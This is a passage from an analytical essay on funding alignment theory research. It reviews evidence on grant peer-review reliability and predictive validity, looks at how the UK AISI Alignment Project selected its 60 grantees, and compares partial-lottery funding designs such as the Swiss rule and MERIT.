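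Having twelve reviewers assess each application is not feasible for small grants. Grantmaking.ai would have needed almost 7,000 reviews for its 581 applications to give away $1 million. Even Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI, which had twelve reviewers, divided the papers among them.

### What the studies found

Studies of large funders tend to find single-reviewer values between 0.2 and 0.3. *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) found an ICC of 0.26 across 23,414 ratings of 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund, from all fields. The fund used 2.8 reviewers per proposal on average, and averaging their ratings raises the reliability to about 0.5. *A multilevel cross-classified modelling approach to peer review of grant proposals* (Jayasinghe, Marsh and Bond) found values of 0.21 in the social sciences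 and humanities and 0.19 in science for the Australian Research Council.

The most pessimistic result comes from Pier's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, which staged mock NIH panels with experienced reviewers and real applications. In 2018 the team compared the scores 43 reviewers gave to 25 applications and estimated the intraclass correlation (ICC) at zero (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.14). One of the researchers, quoted in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), said that each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers gave very different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

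A larger experiment at the same university gave a slightly higher figure. *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) used reviews of 48 NIH proposals by 412 scientists, with about 26 reviewers for each proposal. It estimated that the overall score had a reliability of only 0.2 with three reviewers and 0.5 with twelve, which implies about 0.08 for a single reviewer.

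The reviewers in this experiment agreed most about the investigator and much less about the project's significance, where a reliability of 0.5 would require 17 to 21 reviewers. Forscher and colleagues suspect that people judge investigators by counting publications and past grants, which is easy to agree on even if it is a poor guide to quality. This is bad for preparadigmatic research, because the main thing a donor wants to know is often whether a problem is worth solving, and a newcomer to the field has few publications or grants to count.

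Reviewers for the European Union's Marie Curie programme, which funds research training and fellowships, agreed much more. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) covers 24,897 proposals, each scored by three reviewers, and reports an ICC of 0.67. This is probably the ICC for the average of the three scores. Final scores had a standard deviation of only 11 points out of 100, and reviewers typically differed from their proposal's average by 5.4 points, which is too much for a single-reviewer ICC of 0.67. If so, the ICC for one reviewer is about 0.40, still well above the Austrian and Australian results. Agreement may be higher because most of these proposals were for individual fellowships, where reviewers score the researcher as well as the science.

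### Why reviewers disagree

The studies so far measure disagreement but explain little of it. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues tried to find the causes in *Why do reviewers disagree?* (September 2026). They collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders between 2013 and 2024, and registered their predictions and methods before the analysis. The main analysis used only 89,284 of these reviews, mostly because many applications had just one review of a given type and so nothing to compare it with.

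Reviewers scored applications from 1 to 7. Hesselberg and colleagues measured disagreement as the distance between a reviewer's score and the average score for that application. This distance was 0.57 points overall. The table shows how much each factor changed the distance when the other factors were held constant.

| Factor | Change in points | As a share of average disagreement |
|---|---|---|
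| Reviewers chosen for expertise in the topic | +0.088 | +15% |
| Humanities compared with mathematics and natural sciences | +0.072 | +13% |
| Ten years later | −0.07 | −12% |
| Reviewers with an in-depth role | −0.032 | −6% |
| More varied grant sizes within a programme (one standard deviation) | −0.013 | −2% |
| Reviewers all of one gender, compared with an even split | −0.01 | −2% |
| More varied reviewer ages (one standard deviation) | +0.007 | +1% |
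| Size of the grant; share of young reviewers | no clear effect | – |

Even the largest effect is less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Hesselberg and colleagues made 15 predictions. The results supported four, showed no significant effect for seven, and were the opposite of what they predicted for the other four.

Hesselberg and colleagues expected specialists to agree more than general panel members, but the specialists agreed less. Specialists may notice more of the questions on which informed people differ, or funders may send them the most complicated applications. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, but a donor can't count on more specialised reviewers to settle a dispute. Asking reviewers to spend more time on each application looks slightly more promising.

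Reviewers' lasting habits, such as harshness or generosity, accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. Adjusting every reviewer's scores for general harshness would reduce disagreement by about 1.5%. Another 24% of the variation came from the applications, some of which divided almost everyone who read them, and 55% was unexplained. Much of the unexplained variation probably comes from how a particular reviewer reacts to a particular application, or from the reviewer's mood that day.

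Differences between fields are harder to interpret. In Norway, reviewers disagreed most in the humanities, and Pina and colleagues also found more disagreement in the panel that covered economics, the social sciences and the humanities. But in Austria, the humanities had among the highest ICCs. These results do not clearly show that reviews are especially unreliable in fields without shared methods.

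Across the four Norwegian funders, the ICC for one reviewer ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Each funder used about 3.5 to 4.7 reviewers per application, and averaging their scores raised the ICC to between 0.50 and 0.65. To reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, the funders would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers per application.

Of the four, the Foundation Dam had both the smallest disagreement in points and the lowest ICC. Its reviewers gave most applications similar scores, which kept disagreements small but did little to distinguish the applications.

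### When most of the proposals are good

The same effect, called restriction of range, is the main reply to the most pessimistic studies. Reviewers who can reliably tell good proposals from bad ones may look unreliable when all the proposals are good, just as bathroom scales that are off by two kilograms can tell an adult from a child but not two adults of nearly the same weight. The 25 applications in the 2018 study all won NIH funding in the end, some only after revision.

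In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) measured reviewer agreement on 2,076 NIH applications that covered the full range of quality. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.34 for a single reviewer's score and 0.61 for the average of three. At the American Institute of Biological Sciences, which organises reviews for other funders, the figures were 0.37 and 0.64. When they removed the weakest applications step by step, the estimates fell to zero once only about the best 70% remained. They conclude that an ICC of zero among strong proposals doesn't show that peer review is arbitrary.

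They are right, but their test exaggerates the effect because they ranked the applications by the same scores whose agreement they then measured. Selecting on those scores removes differences between the applications' average scores but leaves most of the disagreement among reviewers. Under the bell-curve model, choosing the best 70% by true merit would reduce the ICC only from 0.34 to about 0.20. Choosing the best 20% would reduce it to about 0.10, or 0.25 when three reviewers' scores are averaged.

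The next table compares the studies. The values for three reviewers come from the Spearman–Brown formula where a study did not report them.

| Study | Proposals included | One reviewer | Average of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie programme (Pina and colleagues) | All | about 0.40 | 0.67 |
| NIH records (Erosheva and colleagues) | All | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Austrian Science Fund (Mutz and colleagues) | All | 0.26 | 0.51 |
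| Four Norwegian funders (Hesselberg and colleagues) | All | 0.18–0.29 | 0.40–0.55 |
| Australian Research Council (Jayasinghe and colleagues) | Best 78% | 0.19–0.21 | 0.41–0.44 |
| NIH experiment (Forscher and colleagues) | Funded in the end, half in an earlier rejected version | about 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Mock NIH panels, 2018 | Funded in the end | 0 | 0 |

Restriction of range probably explains most of the gap between the last two rows and the rest, but it can't explain why reliability is modest even in studies that include every proposal. None of the reliabilities for the average of three reviewers' scores reaches 0.75, although Erosheva and colleagues use a more lenient rule of thumb that counts 0.6 or higher as good.

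A funder can reject the weakest third of proposals fairly easily, but choosing which of the rest to fund is harder because they span a narrower range of quality. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding in 81–82% of cases for weaker applications, but only 33–35% for the top-scoring ones. Part of this gap exists because most applications fell below the cut-off, which made it easy for two reviewers to agree on a low score. Still, a donor should trust a panel more when it rejects a proposal as clearly bad than when it ranks one good proposal above another.

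Erosheva and colleagues point out that NIH asks reviewers to compare each application with all possible applications, so nobody has properly tested how well reviewers could tell the best applications apart if that were their only task. They suggest adding a second stage for this, perhaps one in which reviewers compare applications directly instead of scoring them. A donor with a shortlist of five theory projects could try this by asking each expert to rank the five.

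### Discussion and training

Pier and colleagues used their mock panels to study how discussion affects agreement. Four panels, with 42 reviewers in total, considered the same pool of 25 applications. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Within a panel, average agreement among the three assigned reviewers rose from 0.09 to 0.55 after discussion. With the other members' scores included, the figure was 0.67.

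Discussion increased agreement among reviewers on the same panel, but agreement between panels fell from 0.23 before discussion to −0.05 afterwards. Three panels gave one application final scores of 20, 29 and 50, where lower is better.

The recordings suggest how this happened. In one case, three reviewers had each settled on a 4 when the chair remarked that this was a very good score for an application with such serious problems. All three changed their scores to 5. Remarks like this gave each panel its own idea of what a 4 meant. The apparent drop in agreement between panels may be partly chance, since only 12 applications were discussed by more than one panel. But there is no sign that discussion brought the panels closer together. Pier and colleagues also cite a Finnish experiment with two panels and 65 applications, in which discussion didn't improve reliability either.

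Meetings between reviewers hardly changed the scores in the Marie Curie programme. Three reviewers scored each proposal at home and then met in Brussels to agree on a score. The agreed scores correlated at 0.957 with the averages of the reviewers' original scores, and 61% of proposals had their score changed by less than two points. A funder that wants a more reliable score would probably do better to spend the travel money on more reviewers.

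Discussion can still correct mistakes of fact. In the 2016 review of MIRI, a short conversation would have alerted one outside reviewer to the related work that another had listed. It makes sense to collect independent scores before any discussion and keep them, so the donor can later see whether reviewers changed their minds because of new information or because a senior colleague spoke first.

The evidence that training helps reviewers agree is limited. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, randomly assigned 75 public health professors to watch or not watch an 11-minute video about NIH's scale. The professors then matched four one-line descriptions, such as "extremely strong" with "negligible weaknesses", to the right number on the scale, without reading any proposals. The ICC was 0.89 with the video and 0.61 without it. The video taught them what the numbers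 mean, which is useful, but it can't teach two people to see the same weaknesses in a proof. A recent review of ten controlled trials of reviewer training, cited by Hesselberg and colleagues, found no clear evidence that any method works.

Funders could instead have fewer reviewers each read more proposals. Jayasinghe, Marsh and Bond (2006), in *A new reader trial approach to peer review in funding research grants*, describe an Australian trial in which a few senior academics each read every proposal in their subdiscipline. The trial aimed to reduce the noise that arises when hundreds of assessors each see only one or two proposals and have little to compare them with. Some evidence suggests that people who rate many proposals are stricter and more reliable than those who rate few. Alignment theory has so few qualified readers that this may be the only practical arrangement, but it also gives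 those readers a lot of power over the field.

### Error or information

The Spearman–Brown formula treats disagreement between reviewers as error, because it assumes that each score is the proposal's true merit plus an independent mistake. In a field without a paradigm, reviewers may disagree because they hold different theories of what the field should be doing, and then there may be no single true merit for their average score to estimate.

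Suppose six reviewers score two proposals from 1 to 10, where higher is better. Three think safety methods for today's AI systems will carry over to far more capable ones, and three think they won't.

| | Reviewers who think methods carry over | Reviewers who think they don't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal A | 8, 8, 7 | 3, 2, 3 | 5.2 |
| Proposal B | 8, 2, 5 | 3, 7, 6 | 5.2 |

A and B have the same average score, but the donor should respond to them differently. B's scores look like noise, so more reviewers would help. A's reviewers split into two camps, each with a clear answer, so more reviewers would only produce a more precise average of two incompatible views. For A, the donor has to decide which camp is more likely to be right about AI.

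Donors need to know what reviewers believe to tell whether a disagreement is reasoned or just noise. Before reviewers read anything, a donor can ask each of them two or three questions that divide the field, then try to find at least two reviewers from each side. If reviewers on the same side disagree as much as reviewers on opposite sides, the disagreement is probably noise. The Norwegian study could not make this comparison because its measure shows only how far apart reviewers are, not whether they have good reasons.

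The 2016 reviews of MIRI contain two kinds of disagreement. The outside reviewers gave such different estimates of how hard the delays paper was that at least one of them must have been badly wrong. The logician and the adviser who disagreed about the HOL paper were answering different questions, so both could have been right, and averaging their scores would have hidden that.

High agreement can also mislead. If a funder picks all its reviewers from one school of thought, their scores may agree closely, but averaging those scores can't remove a mistake that all the reviewers share. This is a real risk in a field as small as alignment theory.

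Averaging also favours proposals that nobody dislikes. A project that every reviewer scores 6 beats one that half score 9 and half score 2, which averages 5.5. A donor who practises hits-based giving may well prefer the second project if its supporters can explain what they see in it and its critics object that it will probably fail, not that it could do harm.

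## Whether panel scores predict results, and how panels treat new ideas

Even when reviewers agree, their scores may have little predictive validity, which is how well scores given before funding forecast the results of the work. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,267 applications to two UK research councils. Scores for the same application had an average correlation of 0.24 between outside reviewers and 0.38 between panel members. The panel members may have agreed more because they had already seen the outside reviewers' scores and comments, so the higher correlation doesn't show that they were better at choosing projects.

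### One set of grants, two conclusions

The best-known evidence that scores predict results is a 2015 study by Danielle Li and Leila Agha, which Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* reprints with notes. Li and Agha counted the publications, citations and patents that came from each of 137,215 research grants the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Each grant had a percentile score, which ranked it among the applications the same committee reviewed that year. Lower scores were better.

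A score that was one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, was associated with 18.6% fewer citations. This could happen if reviewers gave famous applicants good scores because of their reputation, so Li and Agha compared grants reviewed by the same committee in the same year and adjusted for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, career stage and institution. After these adjustments, the same difference in scores was associated with 14.8% fewer citations, 7.3% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents.

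Scores were best at predicting big successes. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 22% fewer papers in the top 0.1% by citations and 16% fewer in the top 5%. But after Li and Agha controlled for the applicant's record, scores did not help predict which grants would produce the least-cited papers. This pattern is encouraging for hits-based giving, where missing a great success is worse than funding a failure.

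A year later, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much more negative conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores at the 20th percentile or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity among these grants. They reached 0.54 on a measure of how well scores separate productive grants from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

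The second study left out the weaker grants, and this restriction of range explains part of the gap between the two studies but can't explain all of it. Under the bell-curve model used earlier for reviewer agreement, scores that explain 1% of the variation within the best fifth of applications would explain only about 4% across all applications.

The two teams also asked different questions. Li and Agha measured average differences, while Fang and colleagues asked whether scores could sort individual grants. In Fang and colleagues' analysis, each additional percentile point still went with 9.6 fewer citations, so a ten-point gap corresponded to 96 citations, and the median grant had about 128. Some of this large average difference may come from changes over time in citation habits and NIH selectiveness, which the analysis did not adjust for.

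But luck matters far more for any one grant. Citations per grant had a standard deviation of 574 in the full sample, so the average for five grants would typically be off by more than 250 citations through chance alone, compared with about 26 for 500 grants. A large funder can so benefit from following scores that are nearly useless to a donor making five grants.

Both analyses suggest that panels can recognise a few exceptional proposals. Fang and colleagues found that grants at the 2nd percentile or better earned significantly more citations, and Li and Agha found that the relationship between scores and results was strongest among the best-scored grants. Between the 3rd and 20th percentiles, a donor should expect the ranking to predict results poorly.

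### The proposals nobody follows up

Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, reviews other studies of predictive validity, and their results are just as mixed.

| Grants studied | Result |
|---|---|
| 6,873 grants from the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute | Scores barely predicted which grants would lead to a top-tenth paper (0.52, where 0.5 is chance) |
| 1,492 cardiovascular grants from the same institute | No steady relationship between rank and any citation measure |
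| 227 funded projects out of 2,063 proposals to a biological sciences funder | Moderate correlation between scores and citations |
| 165 grants that the heart institute funded below its usual cutoff with stimulus money, and 458 above it | No clear difference in citation impact per dollar |

A 2018 review of 105 studies, which Wang also cites, concluded that grant peer review is at best a weak predictor of later performance.

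Nearly all this evidence comes from projects that won funding. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) cites research finding that applicants later drop between a third and a half of rejected projects. If another funder pays for a rejected project, its success depends partly on that money, which is why Li and Agha left out unfunded applications. But a study of funded projects can't show whether a panel turned down a project that would have been a great success, the mistake a hits-based donor fears most.

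Wang avoided this problem by studying conference papers, which exist whether or not the conference accepts them. Wang looked at 10,625 papers rejected by a leading machine learning conference between 2017 and 2024, and could trace later citations for about 70% of them. If the conference had had room for 10% more papers, choosing the rejected papers with the highest average scores would have given better-cited papers than choosing at random.

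Wang also tested a rule that favours papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer. Some funders use a similar rule, giving each reviewer a "golden ticket", a vote that can fund one proposal the rest of the panel would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has done so since 2017. In Wang's data, papers with one strong supporter did about as well as papers drawn at random, and on average 7.75 percentile points worse than the papers with the best average scores.

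This is evidence against preferring a project that divides reviewers over one that they all quite like, but it isn't conclusive for a hits-based donor. Wang compared average citation percentiles, which are a poor measure of very rare successes. Wang also inferred enthusiasm from the gap between the top two scores, and a reviewer who can rescue only one proposal might choose more carefully. The papers were finished work in an established field, and a result is easier to judge than a plan.

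Citations are a poor measure of alignment theory. Theorists often post their work on forums, where citation databases may miss it, and work can be widely cited or used because it makes AI systems more capable, even if it makes them no safer. Judging by any kind of outcome can also be unfair. Thelwall and colleagues give the example of a reasonable vaccine project that its researchers had to abandon because of unexpected side effects. Instead of counting citations, a funder could ask new experts, some years later, to compare what the funded and rejected applicants produced, without telling them who got the money.

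### The penalty for unusual ideas

If reviewers judge new ideas by the standards of old ones, they may reject the work that a preparadigmatic field most needs. Boudreau and colleagues tested for this at a US medical school that was awarding grants for endocrine disease research. They randomly assigned each of 142 researchers 15 of the 150 proposals to score from 1 to 10 for likely impact. The reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them.

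A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords. Boudreau and colleagues then measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature.

After adjusting for the applicants' records and features of the proposals, the researchers estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one, or about one standard deviation of all the scores. Most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised scores.

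This estimate is uncertain even though reviewers were randomly assigned. Boudreau and colleagues could randomise who read a proposal but not how novel it was, and the estimate relies on only 72 proposals, all from within the university. The researchers also could not rule out that very novel proposals really were worse on average.

Random assignment gives firmer evidence about the effect of expertise, because experts close to the topic and experts far from it read the same proposals. Reviewers who had never published on the disease gave scores 0.37 points higher than those who had. On a finer measure of how closely a reviewer's past work matched the proposal, the most distant reviewers gave scores about one point higher than the closest. Boudreau and colleagues think experts notice more faults. But experts penalised novelty no more than outsiders did, so adding outsiders to a panel would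 raise scores without removing the penalty on novelty.

A donor should therefore be careful about comparing a proposal read by specialists with one read by generalists. A proposal from an alignment theory agenda that only a handful of people understand could lose to a less sound one only because its reviewers were specialists who knew which flaws to look for.

Closeness can also help applicants. In an earlier study of NIH committees, Li found that proposals citing a committee member's work were more likely to win funding. The committees' decisions on those proposals also matched later quality more closely, which suggests that the members were both biased and better informed. NIH reviewers know who the applicants are and discuss proposals together, whereas Boudreau's reviewers worked alone on anonymous texts. As at the NIH, reviewers in alignment theory would often know who the applicant was,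 because the field is so small that they would recognise the ideas even without a name.

Other evidence on how panels treat novelty is mixed. The 2018 review that found peer review a weak predictor also concluded that the clearest documented effect of peer review is a bias against innovative work. Li and Agha, however, found that NIH grants with better scores produced more of the most-cited papers, which would be surprising if panels funded only safe projects. But their data can't show how many daring proposals the NIH rejected, and a highly cited paper need not have started as an unusual idea. At ARPA-E, a US government agency for energy research, programme directors choose projects themselves. They tend to favour proposals that reviewers call creative or disagree about, and Wang reports no significant reduction in the projects' short-term performance.

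Together, these studies suggest that panels welcome modest novelty and mark down very unusual work. Nobody has measured this in alignment theory, and it would be difficult to do so because the keyword method needs a large, settled literature for comparison. In a field with rival schools of thought, panels may mark down work from whichever school has the fewest seats.

### How the Alignment Project chose 60 projects

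The largest public example of a panel in this field is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) opened in July 2025. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the Alignment Project received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. It had £27 million available, or about £450,000 for each successful application.

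Applicants first sent a short expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would produce and 200 on the budget. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria:

- Relevance: the work fits the project's aims and addresses a well-defined problem.
- Feasibility: it has clear objectives, methods and expected outcomes, with a realistic budget and timetable.
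- Innovation: it is original and goes beyond small improvements to existing work.
- Actionability: it has tangible outputs and a route to practical use.
- Capacity: the team has the expertise and record to deliver it.

UK AISI planned to tell applicants the result of the first stage a week after the deadline. At half an hour each, reading 800 applications once would take ten people a full working week. This stage rejected about seven out of eight applicants, so most of the selection depended on UK AISI's own "research sponsors" quickly reading short texts. Shortlisted applicants then spent three or four weeks improving their proposals with a sponsor, and a separate group of expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full versions.

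The criteria include innovation, but they also favour research whose results the applicant can describe in advance. A theorist who wants to find the right definition of "agent" may struggle to promise a tangible output. Applicants had to pass all five criteria, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), so a brilliant idea could fail because of a vague plan. A proposal with an independent 80% chance of passing each criterion would pass all five only 33% of the time. ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is one of the project's backers, but in its own programmes it expects proposals to be strong on some criteria and weak on others, which probably suits unusual theory better.

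UK AISI told applicants that it had no preference between theoretical and empirical work, and the winners include projects in mathematics, learning theory and economics. But it hasn't published scores, so outsiders can't tell how theoretical proposals fared compared with others of similar quality.

The final cutoff also depended on when money arrived. The project began with just over £15 million, enough for about 33 average-sized grants. New partners then added £12 million. Without that money, nearly half the winners might have been rejected with the same proposals.

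### Conflicts of interest and of belief

UK AISI usefully kept research sponsors off the final panel to avoid "advocacy bias", since a sponsor who has spent weeks improving a proposal will naturally want it to win. It also said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage on, but did not tell applicants what the rules were. ARIA's rules are more specific. A programme director with a real or perceived conflict must step aside and can't see the proposal, and another director leads the evaluation.

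One of the three grants UK AISI described in its announcement went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, who is also one of the seven expert advisers named on the project's website. The advisers' stated role is to guide the project's direction and research focus, and there is no public sign that Bengio took part in the decision. LawZero may well have deserved the grant, and a fund that barred every organisation linked to an adviser would lose some of its best applicants. But UK AISI did not mention Bengio's advisory role in the announcement or say how it handled that role, and a sentence on each would have made the decision easier to trust.

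Some of the money comes from companies whose systems the research is meant to make safe, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence the selection process and only allows the project to fund more proposals that had already passed review. That is reassuring about OpenAI, but UK AISI's guidance allowed each funder in the coalition to score applications by its own criteria, and UK AISI has not said which funders did so.

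Such ties are hard to avoid when so few people can judge the work. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Geoffrey Irving was UK AISI's chief scientist when the fund opened. He later co-founded Resolution, which Coefficient Giving funds. People who shape one funder's agenda can apply to another for funding a year later. *An Alignment Journal* describes a planned journal for the field whose founders also treat expert reviewing effort as scarce and intend to ration it.

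Recusal can deal with a reviewer's financial or personal ties to an applicant, but not with beliefs about which approach will succeed, because every expert in a preparadigmatic field has them. Two of the project's advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, publicly favour methods that offer provable guarantees. UK AISI says its list of research priorities is most detailed in areas where its own teams and collaborators have worked, such as scalable oversight and debate, and warns applicants not to read this as a ranking. Its staff presumably know those areas best. Boudreau's experiment suggests they would judge proposals close to their own work more harshly, while Li's study suggests the opposite.

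A funder can't find reviewers without such commitments, so it should at least disclose them. *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* does this by explaining what one grant evaluator looks for in work on corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it. The evaluator would value redirecting someone's career from AI capabilities to alignment far more than the project a $25,000 grant paid for. Applicants who read this know what kind of judgment to expect, whereas UK AISI's applicants knew the criteria but not the views of the people applying them.

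### Where panels earn their cost

Panels have advantages over a single grantmaker. The Alignment Project's winners work in fields from cognitive science to economics, and one person is unlikely to be able to judge all of them well. A panel can also be more accountable. UK AISI published its criteria, timetable and list of winners, which is more than many private donors do. But applicants who missed the shortlist got no individual feedback. UK AISI first promised another round for summer 2026, which would have let them revise and reapply, but later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year.

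The strongest argument for panels is that they filter out weak work. Even Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can tell a sound proposal from a seriously flawed one. AI could give a large fund some help with this. Thelwall and colleagues found that scores from Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small Google model, had an average correlation of 0.26 with reviewers' average scores, even though the model saw only parts of each application. They suggest using such scores to help identify the weakest proposals or to replace one reviewer. Today's best models may do better. But a model that imitates reviewers could also learn their dislike of unusual ideas, and agreeing with reviewers doesn't prove that it can predict results.

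The Alignment Project is well placed to test how well a panel chooses among good proposals, because it turned down 41 applicants after developing their full proposals. If UK AISI kept the scores, it could ask independent experts in 2028 to compare what those applicants and the 60 winners have achieved. The grants would explain some of the difference, but any outstanding work by the 41 would be the first direct evidence of what an alignment panel misses.

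## Funding lotteries: choosing by chance among good proposals

If panels are good at rejecting weak proposals but poor at ranking strong ones, a funder could ask reviewers only to reject the weak ones, then choose partly by chance among the rest. This approach is called partial randomisation. The Health Research Council of New Zealand began using it in 2013, and funders in Switzerland, Austria, Germany and the UK have since tried their own versions. These differ mainly in how many proposals enter the draw, which largely determines how much a funder loses by using a lottery.

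### How the draws work

In the simplest design, reviewers reject every proposal below a minimum standard, and the funder draws the winners from the rest with equal odds. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) lists several funders that work this way. This design saves time because reviewers only have to decide whether each proposal meets the standard, but it gives a proposal that every reviewer loved the same chance as one that barely passed.

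A second design avoids this by funding the best proposals outright and using a lottery only for the borderline ones. Luck probably already decides many borderline cases. Wang cites an Australian study that simulated different sets of reviewers for 2,705 applications. Of the 620 that had won funding, 59% would have missed out with some sets of reviewers.

The funder still has to decide which proposals are borderline. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, do this with a statistical model:

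1. The model uses the reviewers' scores to estimate each proposal's expected rank, the average position it would hold given the uncertainty in the scores. It also gives a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability.
2. The budget sets a provisional funding line. With money for 50 proposals, the line is at the 50th-best expected rank.
3. The funder accepts proposals whose whole interval is better than the line and rejects those whose whole interval is worse.
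4. The remaining money goes to proposals drawn from those whose intervals cross the line.

Goldberg and colleagues propose an alternative called MERIT, which needs only a range of plausible scores for each proposal. This could be the range from the lowest reviewer's score to the highest. If two ranges overlap, MERIT treats either proposal as possibly the better one. It then sets each proposal's odds of funding so that, on average, as many top proposals as possible are funded under the least favourable ranking the ranges allow. For example, if a funder has one grant and two proposals it can't tell apart, a coin flip will pick the better one half the time, whichever it is, while always picking the first may always be wrong.

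MERIT also guarantees *ex post validity*, which means that if one proposal's range lies entirely above another's, the funder never funds the weaker one while rejecting the stronger. The table shows how this works with three proposals and two grants, using the midpoint of each range as the best estimate of the score.

| Proposal | Plausible scores | Chance in a draw among all three | Chance under the Swiss rule | Chance under MERIT |
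|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 to 9 | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 5 to 8 | 67% | 100% | 50% |
| C | 4 to 6 | 67% | 0% | 50% |

A is better than C, since its lowest plausible score is above C's highest. If all three pass the threshold, a simple draw will pick B and C and reject A a third of the time, and the funder would have to explain to A's applicants why it funded C instead. The Swiss rule and MERIT both prevent this, but they differ on B and C, whose ranges overlap between 5 and 6. The Swiss rule draws its line at B's estimate of 6.5, which is above C's range, so B is funded. MERIT treats the overlap as a tie and chooses between B and C by coin flip.

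With real scores, interval methods may leave little to chance. In Swiss data on 353 proposals from 2020, the Swiss rule put 13 proposals (3.7%) into the draw, and MERIT put in 3.4%. But the share depends heavily on how the funder constructs the intervals. When Goldberg and colleagues allowed each missing review to take any possible score, both methods left about 27% of the proposals to chance.

In all these designs, a small change in scores can greatly change a proposal's chance of funding. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) gives an example with eight proposals and two grants. One proposal wins outright and two others share a draw for the second grant. If one reviewer gives a fourth proposal one more point, it joins the draw, so its chance rises from zero to a third and the chances of the other two fall from a half to a third. In real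 conference data, a one-point change in a single review could change a paper's chance by more than 30 percentage points under either the Swiss rule or MERIT. A funder that adopts a lottery because it distrusts small differences in scores would presumably not want them to have such large effects.

A funder can make the chance of winning rise steadily with a proposal's score. In one example with four proposals, two grants and scores from 0 to 1, a proposal scoring 0.3 or less loses, a score of 0.4 gives a 20% chance, a score of 0.7 gives an 80% chance, and a score of 0.8 or more wins. The funder chooses the slope of the line relating chance to score, then shifts the whole line up or down until the chances add up to the number of grants. A flatter slope limits the influence of any one review but lets more weak proposals through.

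A funder can't always have both smoothness and ex post validity. If the ranges are very narrow and don't overlap, validity requires strict ranking, so a tiny change in score can turn a certain winner into a certain loser. The smooth lottery is easier for a small donor to run because it needs only average scores and a spreadsheet.

### What a lottery costs in quality

Suppose a funder has 100 proposals and money for ten, and three reviewers score each proposal. As in the earlier calculations, assume that true merit and reviewers' errors both follow bell curves and that the average of three scores has a reliability of 0.5. The correlation between average score and true merit is the square root of the reliability, or about 0.71. A proposal that scores one standard deviation above the mean therefore has an expected merit 0.71 standard deviations above the mean.

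The winners' average gain in merit is their average score, in standard deviations above the mean, multiplied by 0.71. The top tenth of a bell curve averages 1.755, so strict ranking gains 1.24. If the funder takes the top five and draws five more from the next ten, the two groups average 2.06 and 1.30. The winners then average 1.68, for a gain of 1.19. Drawing all ten winners from the top half, which averages only 0.80, gains 0.56.

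The table also includes a smooth lottery, in which a proposal's chance of winning rises from zero to certainty over one standard deviation of scores. About 20 proposals have some chance of winning, and three of them are certain to win. The last two columns cover a single outstanding proposal whose merit is 2.5 standard deviations above average, about as good as the best of 100 usually is.

| How the funder picks ten from 100 | Average merit of the winners | Chance that the best proposal wins | Chance if reviewers mark it down heavily |
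|---|---|---|---|
| Ten highest scores | 1.24 | 75% | 9% |
| Five highest, then five drawn from the next ten | 1.19 | 71% | 10% |
| Smooth lottery | 1.19 | 71% | 10% |
| Ten drawn from the top half | 0.56 | 20% | 14% |
| Ten drawn from all 100 | 0 | 10% | 10% |

A narrow lottery loses about 4% of the gain from ranking, and a draw from the top half loses 55%. These percentages don't depend on how reliable the reviewers are. With one reviewer per proposal, the first, second and fourth rows all fall by the same proportion, to 0.88, 0.84 and 0.40. Noisy scores alone are therefore not a reason to use a lottery, because a noisy score is still better than none. A funder would do better to rank proposals on one review each (0.88) than to pay for three reviews each and draw from the top half (0.56).

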